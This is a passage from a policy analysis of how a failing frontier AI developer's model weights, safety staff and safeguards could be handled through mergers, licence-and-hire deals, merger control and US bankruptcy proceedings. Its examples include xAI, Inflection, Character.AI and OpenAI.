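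Many staff left xAI despite its merger with SpaceX, which should have made them easier to keep. SpaceX took over xAI's employee share plans, so people whose shares would have been worthless in an insolvency instead held awards in a much larger company. Half of xAI's founders had left by February, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, and some of those who left were using money from the merger to start their own companies. By April, 11 of the 12 founders had reportedly gone, leaving only Musk, according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. Musk said he had let some people go to work faster.

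Departures on this scale can reduce the value of what a parent company has bought, though founders are not necessarily the people who keep the safeguards running. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that one investor group asked about testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in value. SpaceX warned investors that it was still integrating its AI business and that continued turnover could hurt morale.

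It is harder to say how the merger with SpaceX affected xAI's safety work, because former employees say xAI did little of it before the merger. "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," one of them said in February, as quoted by The Decoder. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that an engineer who left before the merger later sued, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns.

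The evidence since then is mixed. In September SpaceX launched Grok 4.7, a new version of xAI's model, with safety upgrades (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). But in its prospectus SpaceX still listed a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode among Grok's features, and acknowledged that such modes carry a higher risk of explicit or exploitative content. The merger gave xAI's models a solvent owner, but it is weak evidence on whether a parent company would preserve a good safety team, because xAI does not seem to have had one.

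A parent can also move an acquired developer's computers to other work. In May, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that was originally built for xAI and has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A parent of a failing developer could similarly cut the computing capacity used for monitoring, so the merger agreement should set a minimum for that capacity.

Keeping xAI as a subsidiary was meant to contain its legal problems. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer quoted by MEXC, said an acquired company's earlier liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's if the company survives as a subsidiary. But in May Musk said he would dissolve xAI as a separate company. If a subsidiary merges into its parent, the parent normally takes on the subsidiary's debts.

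Claimants may pursue the parent in any case. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), New Mexico has sued SpaceX as well as xAI, X and Musk, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the companies ignored warnings from staff. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. A rich buyer would have to allow for such cases in the price it offers for a developer with a history of harm.

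### Licence-and-hire: Inflection and Character.AI

A licence-and-hire deal avoids most of these liabilities. The larger company pays the developer for a licence to its technology, usually non-exclusive, and for a promise not to sue over the hiring. It offers jobs to the people it wants, who resign and join it. The developer passes much of the money to its investors and continues with the remaining staff.

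Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, in March 2024. It hired two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the roughly 70 staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for the licence. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier. Under a new chief executive, Inflection kept Pi running with limits on use, turned to selling software to businesses and stopped trying to build frontier models.

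Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose users create and talk to AI characters. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, licensed the company's models, and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) calls this a unique route to "acquiring" a company. Character.AI kept its users, name and legal problems, but BetaKit reports that it abandoned its own foundation models after the deal. It then relied on other companies' models and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

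In both cases, most of the people who understood the models best left the company that still owned them. They may have been able to work with a licensed copy of the weights at their new employer, while the original copy stayed at a company that had lost its experts. This did little harm in 2024 because neither company's models were especially dangerous, but a frontier developer's models could be.

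Training several people for each critical task gives little protection against selective hiring, because a larger company would ask who the best engineers are and might hire them all on the same day.

These problems have fairly simple remedies if the developer's board insists on them before it signs. The larger company could run the safeguards for the old service until the remaining staff pass their drills. The old company could also give up its copies of the most capable models and keep only those it can still supervise. Part of the fee could pay for this work. The hypothetical reserve of $367.5 million would have taken 57% of Inflection's reported fee but only 14% of Character.AI's. Investors would object because they expect that money back.

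The larger company may also be sued. Families who said Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children sued Google as well, and in 2025 a Florida judge refused to dismiss the claims against it. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle several of these cases.

### What Microsoft could do with OpenAI's models

Some partners already have rights that would survive a change of owner. Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models are the best documented. During the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that customers need not worry even if OpenAI "disappeared tomorrow". In *Satya Nadella on hiring Sam Altman* (Swisher, 2023), he explained that Microsoft had the people, computing capacity, data and all the rights it needed to carry on.

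The two companies have rewritten the terms twice since then. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, it kept rights to the models' architecture and weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. It also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for research or internal use, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but other companies can now receive licences too. Microsoft did not mention research methods in the later announcement, so it is unclear whether its rights to them still apply.

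If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could therefore probably keep running the released models, adapting them and selling access to them. Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud for years, using its own misuse filters, so it would be far better prepared than the software company that has the weights but no team.

Neither company has published what the contract provides for in an insolvency, but US bankruptcy law gives licensees some protection. If a bankrupt company abandons a contract that licenses intellectual property such as trade secrets or copyrights, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the licensee keep using that property for the rest of the term. The licensee keeps only the rights it had when the bankruptcy began, must continue to pay any royalties and cannot demand updates or technical help. Microsoft would have the models as they stood when the bankruptcy began,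 and its own engineers would have to deal with any new jailbreaks.

The April terms would leave little for OpenAI's creditors in this situation. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, so unless it owes some other fee, it could sell access to the models until 2032 without paying the estate anything. A buyer of OpenAI's weights would have to compete with Microsoft selling the same models, so it would bid less. The licence is better for safety than for creditors, because one capable company could keep the models supervised while others argued over the estate. But if a trustee deleted OpenAI's weights, Microsoft would still have its copies.

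Microsoft would also have conflicting interests. It owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that OpenAI told investors Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual accounts, as reported in Prior (2026), *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. As a shareholder and creditor, Microsoft would want OpenAI to sell for a high price, but it would have less reason to pay that price itself because its licence already lets it use the models.

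A licence also brings no staff. Microsoft could make job offers, as it did in 2023, but so could everyone else.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. No other leading developer is known to have made this promise. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger, according to the Charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

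The promise still formally stands. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed and to explain how it would carry out the promise.

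OpenAI's promise depends on a rival's progress, so running out of money would not trigger it. OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI. The attorneys general might be able to enforce the agreements, but a rival or an employee probably could not.

Creditors would be the biggest obstacle. If OpenAI were insolvent and gave its weights to a rival for nothing, its creditors could ask a court to reverse the gift as a fraudulent transfer. The promise would therefore be most useful while OpenAI was still solvent, or as a reason to choose a careful buyer among several offering a fair price.

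Another part of the restructuring may matter more in a sale. When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear whether choosing who receives the weights counts as such a decision. If it does, the directors could accept a lower bid from a safer buyer without breaching their duty to shareholders, though creditors might still object.

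The nonprofit that oversees the company has a safety committee that can halt the release of models. The committee's chair testified that it had formally asked for delays twice. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The members would struggle to compare several bidders' security in the few weeks a distressed sale might allow.

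### The competition-law objection

A promise to stop competing and help a rival also creates a problem under competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete. Buying the rival creates a similar problem, because the buyers best able to run a failed developer's models safely are its closest competitors. In the US, section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

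US agencies measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a market, the score is 2,250. If the largest buys the smallest, the score rises by 600, to 2,850. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. This presumption would apply if any of the other four bought the smallest developer, because even a purchase by the second smallest would raise the score by 300.

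The objection goes beyond prices because, with fewer developers, fewer independent teams look for flaws in one another's models, and a mistake in one company's safeguards affects more people. The surviving companies also gain political and economic power.

The merging companies can argue that the competition will disappear anyway if the developer is about to close. US courts have accepted this failing-firm defence in principle since 1930, but it is hard to use. The companies must show that the developer will soon be unable to pay its debts, could not successfully reorganise in bankruptcy, and tried in good faith to find a buyer that would harm competition less. Under the US merger guidelines, any offer above the assets' liquidation value counts as a reasonable alternative.

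These conditions fit a frontier developer badly. The company can most easily prove that it is failing when its cash is nearly gone, but by then its security engineers may have left. The search for another buyer also favours a smaller company that could not run the safeguards over a rival that could. If a start-up with no response team offers slightly more than liquidation value, the defence may fail. A judge or agency might give some weight to safety, but the test does not require them to.

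A merger review can take long enough to cause problems even if regulators approve the deal. After companies notify US agencies of a large deal, they usually have to wait 30 days, and a full investigation can last most of a year. The imaginary developer that spends $1 billion a month would need about $12.37 billion to cover a twelve-month sale and the safety reserve, more than the $10 billion it started with. The buyer can lend the developer money during the review but may not take control of it, so the buyer cannot simply send in its own security team.

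A regulator can act on this argument, but the facts can change quickly. In April 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally cleared Amazon's investment in the food-delivery company Deliveroo because the pandemic seemed likely to put Deliveroo out of business. By June Deliveroo had recovered and the CMA dropped that reasoning, though it later cleared the deal on other grounds.

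Licence-and-hire deals can be subject to merger control. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger. It allowed the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. A rival making such a deal with a leading developer could not rely on that argument.

The most practical approach is probably for the developer to contact the agencies as soon as its board starts looking for a buyer, and to give them evidence of which bidders can secure the models. An agency could also accept a narrower deal, in which a rival might guard the weights and employ the safety-critical staff for six months while the developer sold its customer business to someone else.

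### Whether legal safety duties follow the models

The buyer's legal duties depend partly on how it buys. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as large and has to follow a published safety framework.

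If a buyer purchases the whole company that trained the model, that company still exists and keeps its duties. Affiliates' revenue counts when deciding whether a developer is large, so a parent with enough revenue would keep the developer in that category even if the developer's own sales collapsed. SpaceX evidently thinks these laws concern it, because its prospectus lists California's and New York's among the rules that could restrict its AI products.

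If a buyer takes only the weights and has never trained a frontier model itself, the plain words of SB 53 do not seem to make it a frontier developer. A private equity firm or a software company could then run a dangerous model without a published framework. Further training might bring the buyer under the law, because the count of computing operations includes both the original run and later modifications. But the wording refers to computing that the developer used, so the buyer could argue that the seller's operations do not count towards its own total. A buyer that is already a leading developer would be covered because of its own models.

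A licence-and-hire deal opens the same gap more slowly. The old company remains a frontier developer because it trained the model. But if its revenue falls below $500 million in 2027, it stops being a large frontier developer in 2028. It would then no longer have to follow a framework, even though its weights would be just as capable as before. It would still have to report serious incidents.

New York's legislature partly addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. Under that version, if a developer transfers all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient becomes the responsible developer. The clause would cover an outright sale of the weights but not a licence, because a licensor keeps its rights. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. If the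 clause did not survive those amendments, New York has the same gap.

Even where duties follow the model, they may be weaker than the safety policy the public knows. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework omits several commitments in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, including one to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, and a buyer of the company would take on that risk. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small in a deal worth billions.

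### Contract terms that protect the know-how

The sale contract therefore has to do much of what the law does not. The following terms would address the problems that the earlier deals and the law leave open:

- The buyer completes the purchase only if enough named staff have accepted its job offers, for example four people for each critical task.
- The seller hands over its records with the weights: the message archive, the examples that trained the filters, the case files on abusers, the lists of banned and approved accounts, and any older models the safeguards use.
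- The seller guarantees that its list of model copies is complete, and pays if another copy turns up.
- The buyer keeps back part of the price for a year and releases it when staff have passed agreed drills.
- For the first 90 days, the buyer may make a filter stricter but not looser without approval from the original safeguards team.
- The buyer agrees to follow SB 53 as if it had trained the model itself, and to require the same of anyone to whom it later sells or licenses the weights.

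If the sale depends on staff accepting jobs with the buyer, a buyer that wants to escape a bad deal could make poor offers so that they refuse. The contract should therefore set a minimum salary. Withholding part of the price encourages the sellers to help with the handover, but the buyer could then keep that money by failing the drills, which would save it $500 million on a $5 billion sale with 10% held back. An outside tester should judge the drills, and staff whom the buyer dismisses should not count against the sellers.

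Privacy law may also prevent the seller from handing over whole case files, and customers may not have agreed to let a new company read their conversations. The parties could remove names from most of the records and let a small team keep the rest, with names, to trace abusers.

Enforcement is the weakest part. After the sale, the developer's former shareholders have their money and little interest in how the buyer treats the safeguards, and the buyer now owns the developer, so the developer won't enforce the contract against it. The contract should give a third party, such as a trust or a government institute that tests models, the right to inspect the safeguards and go to court. DeepMind's founders had no such third party to enforce Google's promises. A buyer will accept this most readily while other bidders are still competing, which gives the board another reason to start the sale early.

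## Bankruptcy: selling or reorganising the developer under a court

A developer may find no private buyer if its suppliers refuse to reduce what it owes them. A US bankruptcy court can let the developer reject its computing contracts and sell its weights, code and data free of most old debts. The developer cannot sell its staff, however, so this route risks separating the models from the people who keep them safe.

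### Character.AI's path to bankruptcy

The most relevant real case is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It no longer built its own models, and by 2025 it relied more than ever on open ones such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, according to its chief executive in an interview covered by Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. Its bankruptcy is therefore good evidence of how a court handles staff, users and safeguards, but weak evidence of how it would sell a dangerous model.

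BetaKit, citing the bankruptcy papers, put the company's monthly operating expenses in 2025 at $18.5 million, mostly for computing. Revenue in December 2025 was $2.8 million. The company switched to cheaper models, cut staff and sold advertising, which nearly halved its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in late 2024. It also sought money from 28 potential partners and received one offer, which proved unworkable, according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* (2026). Revenue reached $5.3 million in August 2026, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

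It nevertheless had about $57 million in cash and investments when it filed, according to *Les documents relatifs à la faillite de Character.ai* (2026). That would have covered more than six months of losses, so the company could keep its service open while it looked for buyers.

Staff were the more urgent problem. By late summer, employees were leaving so fast that managers doubted the company could survive, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. In September Disney hired most of the staff and let them keep working on the platform during the sale. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of the 86 employees moved, and that Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years. That is nine times the $20 million it offered for a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology.

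Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney insisted on completing the licence through bankruptcy because Character.AI's cash was shrinking and its legal risks were growing. Families suing Character.AI had also sued Google after Google's private deal with the company, so a careful buyer may prefer a court sale even when a private one is possible.

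### From the filing to the sale

As soon as a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay bars most creditors from suing it, seizing its property or cutting it off over old debts. A cloud provider about to suspend an AI developer's storage over an unpaid training bill must generally keep serving the developer, as long as it pays for what it uses from then on. Clauses that let a supplier end a contract because its customer is bankrupt are mostly unenforceable. But the stay does not prevent engineers from resigning or thieves from copying the model weights.

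The company then needs cash. If a lender has a claim on all the company's assets, that usually includes its money in the bank, which it cannot spend without the lender's consent or a judge's permission. Many companies therefore take out an emergency loan. To attract lenders, a judge can let the new loan be repaid before most older debts, and sometimes before existing secured debts if the lenders who hold them remain adequately protected. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues warn that AI companies may struggle to get such loans when it is unclear which assets they own.

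Emergency lenders usually impose a budget and a deadline for the sale. If the budget doesn't include the on-call engineers, the company breaches the loan agreement by paying them. For the imaginary developer, three months of safe operation would cost $97.5 million before retention pay, compared with $3 billion for continuing to spend at the full rate.

The developer could also ask the court to make secured lenders pay for guarding the weights. Bankruptcy law lets a company charge secured lenders for the necessary costs of preserving their collateral, to the extent that the lenders benefit. Emergency lenders often require the company to waive this right, so the developer should ask the judge to reserve a fixed sum for the safety team in the order that approves the loan. These orders already set aside money for lawyers' fees.

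Everything the company owns when it files becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, including the weights it trained, its code, its logs and its message archive. Bankruptcy does not expand the company's rights, so the estate does not own the chips the company rents or the data it licenses from others.

The archive may be worth more than expected. *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), an article by lawyers at Spencer Fane, points out that AI developers will pay for years of technical discussions, code reviews and human feedback as training data. This could leave a new safety team without the archive it needs, because the estate might raise more by selling the archive and the weights to different bidders. Lawyers also have to remove confidential legal advice and other companies' secrets before a sale, so a seller in a hurry may leave the archive out.

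Next the company decides which unfinished contracts to keep. It can keep a contract if it makes up the missed payments, and can usually transfer it to a buyer even if the contract forbids transfers. If it rejects a contract, the supplier has an ordinary claim for damages that ranks behind the secured lenders. A developer could shed computing commitments worth tens of billions of dollars this way.

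The main exception is licences to use other people's intellectual property. Courts have held that a bankrupt company cannot transfer a non-exclusive licence without the owner's consent. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, the company may not even be able to keep such a licence under the test used in Delaware and California. Courts in Texas and Massachusetts are more lenient, so a developer that depends on licensed data or software has to consider where to file. Nobody yet knows whether it becomes unlawful to use a model after a publisher ends the licence for data used to train it.

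Finally, the company sells its assets, usually in a section 363 sale. It chooses an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price. The stalking horse normally receives a fee if somebody outbids it. Other bidders inspect the documents and compete at an auction, and a judge decides whether to approve the result.

Character.AI went from filing for bankruptcy to auction in seven weeks. It filed on 12 October with Disney as the opening bidder for the licence. On 14 November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million in cash, as the opening bidder for the platform. After the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs agreed to pay $24.7 million in cash as part of a package worth $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A Delaware court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December,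 and Character.AI hopes to complete them around the end of the month.

If the judge approves the sales, Disney will have most of the staff and a licence that covers some of the safety systems. Smirks and Pangs will have the platform, the models, the users and the adults' chat histories. Former employees now at Disney will help Character.AI "safely operate" the platform for a limited period, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). After that, the new owner will presumably have to rely on the remaining staff and anyone it can hire.

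The attorneys general of 41 states argued that Disney's hiring had hurt other bidders' chances. The judge let the sale process continue anyway, but did not approve the releases from legal claims that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. A frontier developer should still copy one feature of Disney's arrangement: the departing staff had a duty to help the old service before the bankruptcy began.

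### Reorganising the company

A company in Chapter 11 can also survive under a plan that exchanges its debts for shares. The developer in the earlier example has a $12 billion business and $20 billion of computing contracts. In a private sale, any large supplier could block the deal by refusing to take a loss.

In Chapter 11, the developer could reject the contracts and, if it had no other large debts, give the suppliers all the shares in the reorganised company. The suppliers would lose 40% of what the developer owes them, as in a private sale. But they would vote on the plan as a group, and it would bind all of them if more than half of those voting accepted it and those who accepted held at least two-thirds of the voting debt.

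Reorganisation disrupts the safeguards least because the company keeps its weights, records and the contracts it needs. It may still lose its staff, because their shares would normally become worthless. The plan would therefore have to offer new shares to the people the company most needs.

A reorganisation plan usually takes longer to agree than a sale, and AI models lose value quickly. If newer models halved the value of the business every year, it would lose about 5.6% of its value in each month of negotiation, or roughly $670 million in the first month. That gives creditors a strong reason to choose a quick auction, even when reorganisation would be safer.

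### Chapter 7 and the liquidation of Builder.ai

In Chapter 7, a trustee, usually a lawyer or accountant, takes over the company and must turn its property into money as quickly as the creditors' interests allow. A judge can let the trustee keep the business running for a limited time. If a company in Chapter 11 keeps losing money and has no realistic plan, the judge can convert its case to Chapter 7, so even a well-prepared bankruptcy can end in liquidation.

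By the time a trustee takes over, the company has often dismissed its staff. A trustee with no engineers would not know which cloud bills to pay to keep the logs running, who holds the encryption keys or how many copies of the weights exist. Trustees also normally begin by cutting off former employees' access, which could disable the misuse filter if it runs under one of those accounts.

A trustee can hire former employees, but first has to find them, agree on their pay and often get the court's approval. US law limits the trustee's fee to about 3% of what a large estate pays out. The limit would be about $150 million on a $5 billion sale, so the trustee has a personal reason to prefer the highest price.

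Builder.ai, a London company that promised to build apps with AI, collapsed with little warning in 2025. Investors had once valued it at $1.5 billion. In May, Viola Credit, one of its lenders, took $37 million from its accounts and left it with about $5 million, too little to keep paying its staff. Its US business filed for Chapter 7 in Delaware in June, while its London parent entered a UK insolvency procedure.

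*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* notes that the Builder.ai case did little to settle how courts should treat AI assets, because it was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims. The company had overstated its revenue, and critics alleged that human programmers did much of the work it credited to AI. Chafetz and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy lawyers need technical experts early on to establish what a company's AI actually is and who controls it. Viola's action is more worrying for a frontier developer, because a lender that acts before any court is involved can take the cash that would have paid the safety team.

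### Lending against weights

Model weights fit badly into the Bankruptcy Code's categories of intellectual property, which include trade secrets, patented inventions and works protected by copyright. Copyright requires a human author, but a training run sets the weights automatically. Patents protect inventions, and a file of numbers is not obviously an invention. The remaining option is trade secrecy, but that protection ends if the weights leak.

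A developer can probably pledge its model weights as collateral, as general business property. The lender files a public notice, which normally gives it priority over later lenders but no control over the file. Newer state rules let lenders take control of some digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. Those rules require that one person can exclude everyone else from using the asset, which is hard to guarantee for a file with dozens of copies.

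Valuing the weights is harder still. What a model cost to train is a poor guide to what it can earn, which depends on having chips, data rights and working safeguards. There are also few comparable sales. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its 2024 deal with Character.AI, 135 times what Disney offered for a licence two years later. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the technology had aged and Character.AI had stopped building leading models. But Disney spent most of its money on people, and Google probably did too. A lender that values a model by the price of such a deal could get far less than it expected when it tries to sell the weights alone.

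If the developer defaults before filing for bankruptcy, a lender with a claim on the weights may take possession of them without going to court, provided it does so peacefully. It can then sell them in a "commercially reasonable" way, a standard that concerns price and procedure. Taking possession could mean copying the weights to the computers of a bank or an investment fund.

A bankruptcy filing stops this unless a judge makes an exception. But the lender can still make a credit bid, in which it offers to cancel debt it is owed instead of paying cash. If it wins, a lender with no AI staff owns a frontier model. A loan agreement could prevent this by forbidding the lender to receive a copy of the model and requiring it to sell only to buyers who meet a stated security standard. Lenders might accept such terms to protect the model's resale value.

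### An auction with two bidders

Suppose a failing developer owes its secured lenders $4.8 billion. A software company bids $5 billion for the weights alone. Another AI developer bids $4.5 billion and agrees to employ the safety-critical staff and take over the safeguards, logs and archive. These figures are invented, and the table ignores legal fees and other costs. Its last column adds the failing developer's $367.5 million safe-operation reserve to the lower bid.

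| | $5 billion, weights alone | $4.5 billion with staff and safeguards | Lower bid plus the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders receive | $4.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Other creditors receive | $200 million | Nothing | $67.5 million |
| Safety-critical staff | Lose their jobs | Receive job offers | Receive job offers |
| Safeguards | The buyer must rebuild them | Keep running | Keep running |

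The higher bid is better for every creditor, but the lower one is better for the staff and the public. The lenders could probably block the lower bid, because a company generally needs its lenders' consent to sell their collateral free of their claims for less than it owes them. They could also outbid the other developer by offering to cancel the $4.8 billion they are owed.

US courts can approve the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so a trustee may choose a lower bid for a good reason, but the court may reject that choice. In the 2024 auction of Alex Jones's media company Infowars, the trustee chose a lower bid from The Onion, a satirical publication, because some families of the Sandy Hook victims had agreed to give up part of their share to Jones's other creditors. According to CTV News' *Satire publication The Onion buys Alex Jones' Infowars at auction*, the trustee could not put a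 dollar value on this offer, and the judge was concerned about how the trustee had run the auction. The judge later rejected the bid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alex Jones’ Infowars Gets Bankruptcy Sale Push From AI Company*.

Supporters of the safer bid should therefore express its advantages in dollars. The simplest way to improve the bid is to add money. If the developer had put its reserve in a trust whose rules allowed it to support a buyer who took on the whole safety operation, the safer bid would rise to $4.8675 billion. The lenders would then be paid in full, and the other creditors would receive $132.5 million less than under the higher bid. A government or an industry fund could cover that difference.

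The lenders should also consider whether the higher bid might fail. Suppose regulators block the software company's purchase and the ageing weights then sell for only $3.5 billion. If the chance of this is 15%, the higher bid is worth an average of about $4.6 billion to the lenders, only $105 million more than the lower one. If the chance is above 23%, the lower bid is worth more. A regulator that states its objections before the auction could therefore change the lenders' minds without spending anything.

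Setting security standards for bidders at the start may be the most effective remedy. At the imaginary developer's rates, a year of safe operation costs $390 million. If the software company had to budget for that, its $5 billion bid might fall to about $4.61 billion, so most of its advantage comes from not paying for safety. Creditors would object that the standards lower the price, and the judge would need a legal reason to impose them.

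### Legal grounds for protecting the public

Government agencies can enforce public-safety laws despite the stay. They can continue lawsuits and obtain orders that stop dangerous conduct, but they must wait with other creditors to collect fines. California's SB 53 relies mainly on fines, so it would give the state less power over a bankrupt developer than over a solvent one.

A bankrupt company or its trustee must also follow state law when managing property. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that in November, 42 attorneys general used this rule against Character.AI's sale, arguing that "Bankruptcy does not suspend the law that governs this protected data". But some courts apply the rule only while the business is operating, which could exclude a trustee who is merely selling the weights.

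The Supreme Court's decision in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) could prevent a trustee from abandoning a dangerous model. A trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. *Midlantic* concerned two sites where a bankrupt company had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals. The trustee had stopped the security measures that kept out intruders and prevented fires. By five votes to four, the Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

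Weights that nobody wants to buy could be in much the same position as those sites if a trustee stopped paying for guards and storage. SB 53 might count as the necessary state law, because it requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The developer's own tests could also identify the hazard, for example by showing that the model helps people make biological weapons. But the Court excluded speculative future harm, and creditors would argue that a theft which has not happened is speculative. Even if a court rejected that argument, the estate would have no more money for guards and storage. New York spent about $2.5 million cleaning up one of the oil sites.

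Personal data has more specific protection. When a company wants to sell it in a way that may break its privacy policy, the court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, who reports on the sale but cannot veto it. *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that Character.AI's policy allowed it to disclose data when selling the company, but the company told users in another notice that it did not sell personal information for money. The judge ordered an appointment but gave the ombudsman a narrower role than the states wanted, according to *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026).

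US bankruptcy law does not provide an ombudsman to oversee model weights. Congress could create one similar to the patient-care ombudsman, who monitors the quality of care when a hospital goes bankrupt. Until then, creditors or the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, could ask for an examiner. In 2024 an appeals court ruled in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that judges must grant such a request when a company has more than $5 million of certain debts. A judge could instruct the examiner to inspect the security of the weights.

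### Screening the buyer

The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetics company 23andMe is the best example of outside pressure on a buyer. Regeneron, a drug company, first won the auction with a bid of $256 million and promised to honour 23andMe's privacy policies. More than two dozen states still sued, arguing that genetic data was fundamentally different from the property that companies normally sell in bankruptcy. After the bidding reopened, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with $305 million, according to KIOS's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (2025). The nonprofit pledged to improve the privacy policies and to keep letting customers delete their data. The judge approved the sale although five states still opposed it.

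The states' objections helped secure stronger promises, but the judge did not have to choose between privacy and money, because the nonprofit was also the highest bidder. In the hypothetical AI auction, the safer bidder offers $500 million less, so the judge would have to weigh safety against money.

Character.AI's buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was harder to assess. It was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The purchase agreement did not name the buyer's parent company or investors, and it allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). Character.AI argued that public disclosure would reveal the backer's investment plans. CNA later identified the backer as a venture fund called Octave.

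The states objected to the transfer of children's chats, and Character.AI now says that the buyer will not receive accounts or data from users under 18. The states also complained that the purchase agreement did not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). At a frontier developer, a judge and a security agency should at least learn who owns each bidder before any bidder sees sensitive documents, even if the public does not.

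If the buyer is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review the purchase and impose conditions, and the president can block it. Bankruptcy does not remove these powers. In 2012 the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction for A123 Systems, a bankrupt US battery maker with military customers, for about $257 million. A123 sold its military business separately to a US company, and CFIUS approved Wanxiang's purchase of the rest. A developer could similarly keep its most dangerous models out of a foreign sale.

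However, CFIUS mainly reviews investments in US businesses, so a foreign company that bought only a licence to use the weights, or a copy of them, might avoid review. Export controls could cover such sales. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. It is less clear how far the general controls on technology exports cover weights.

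### The FTX estate's Anthropic shares

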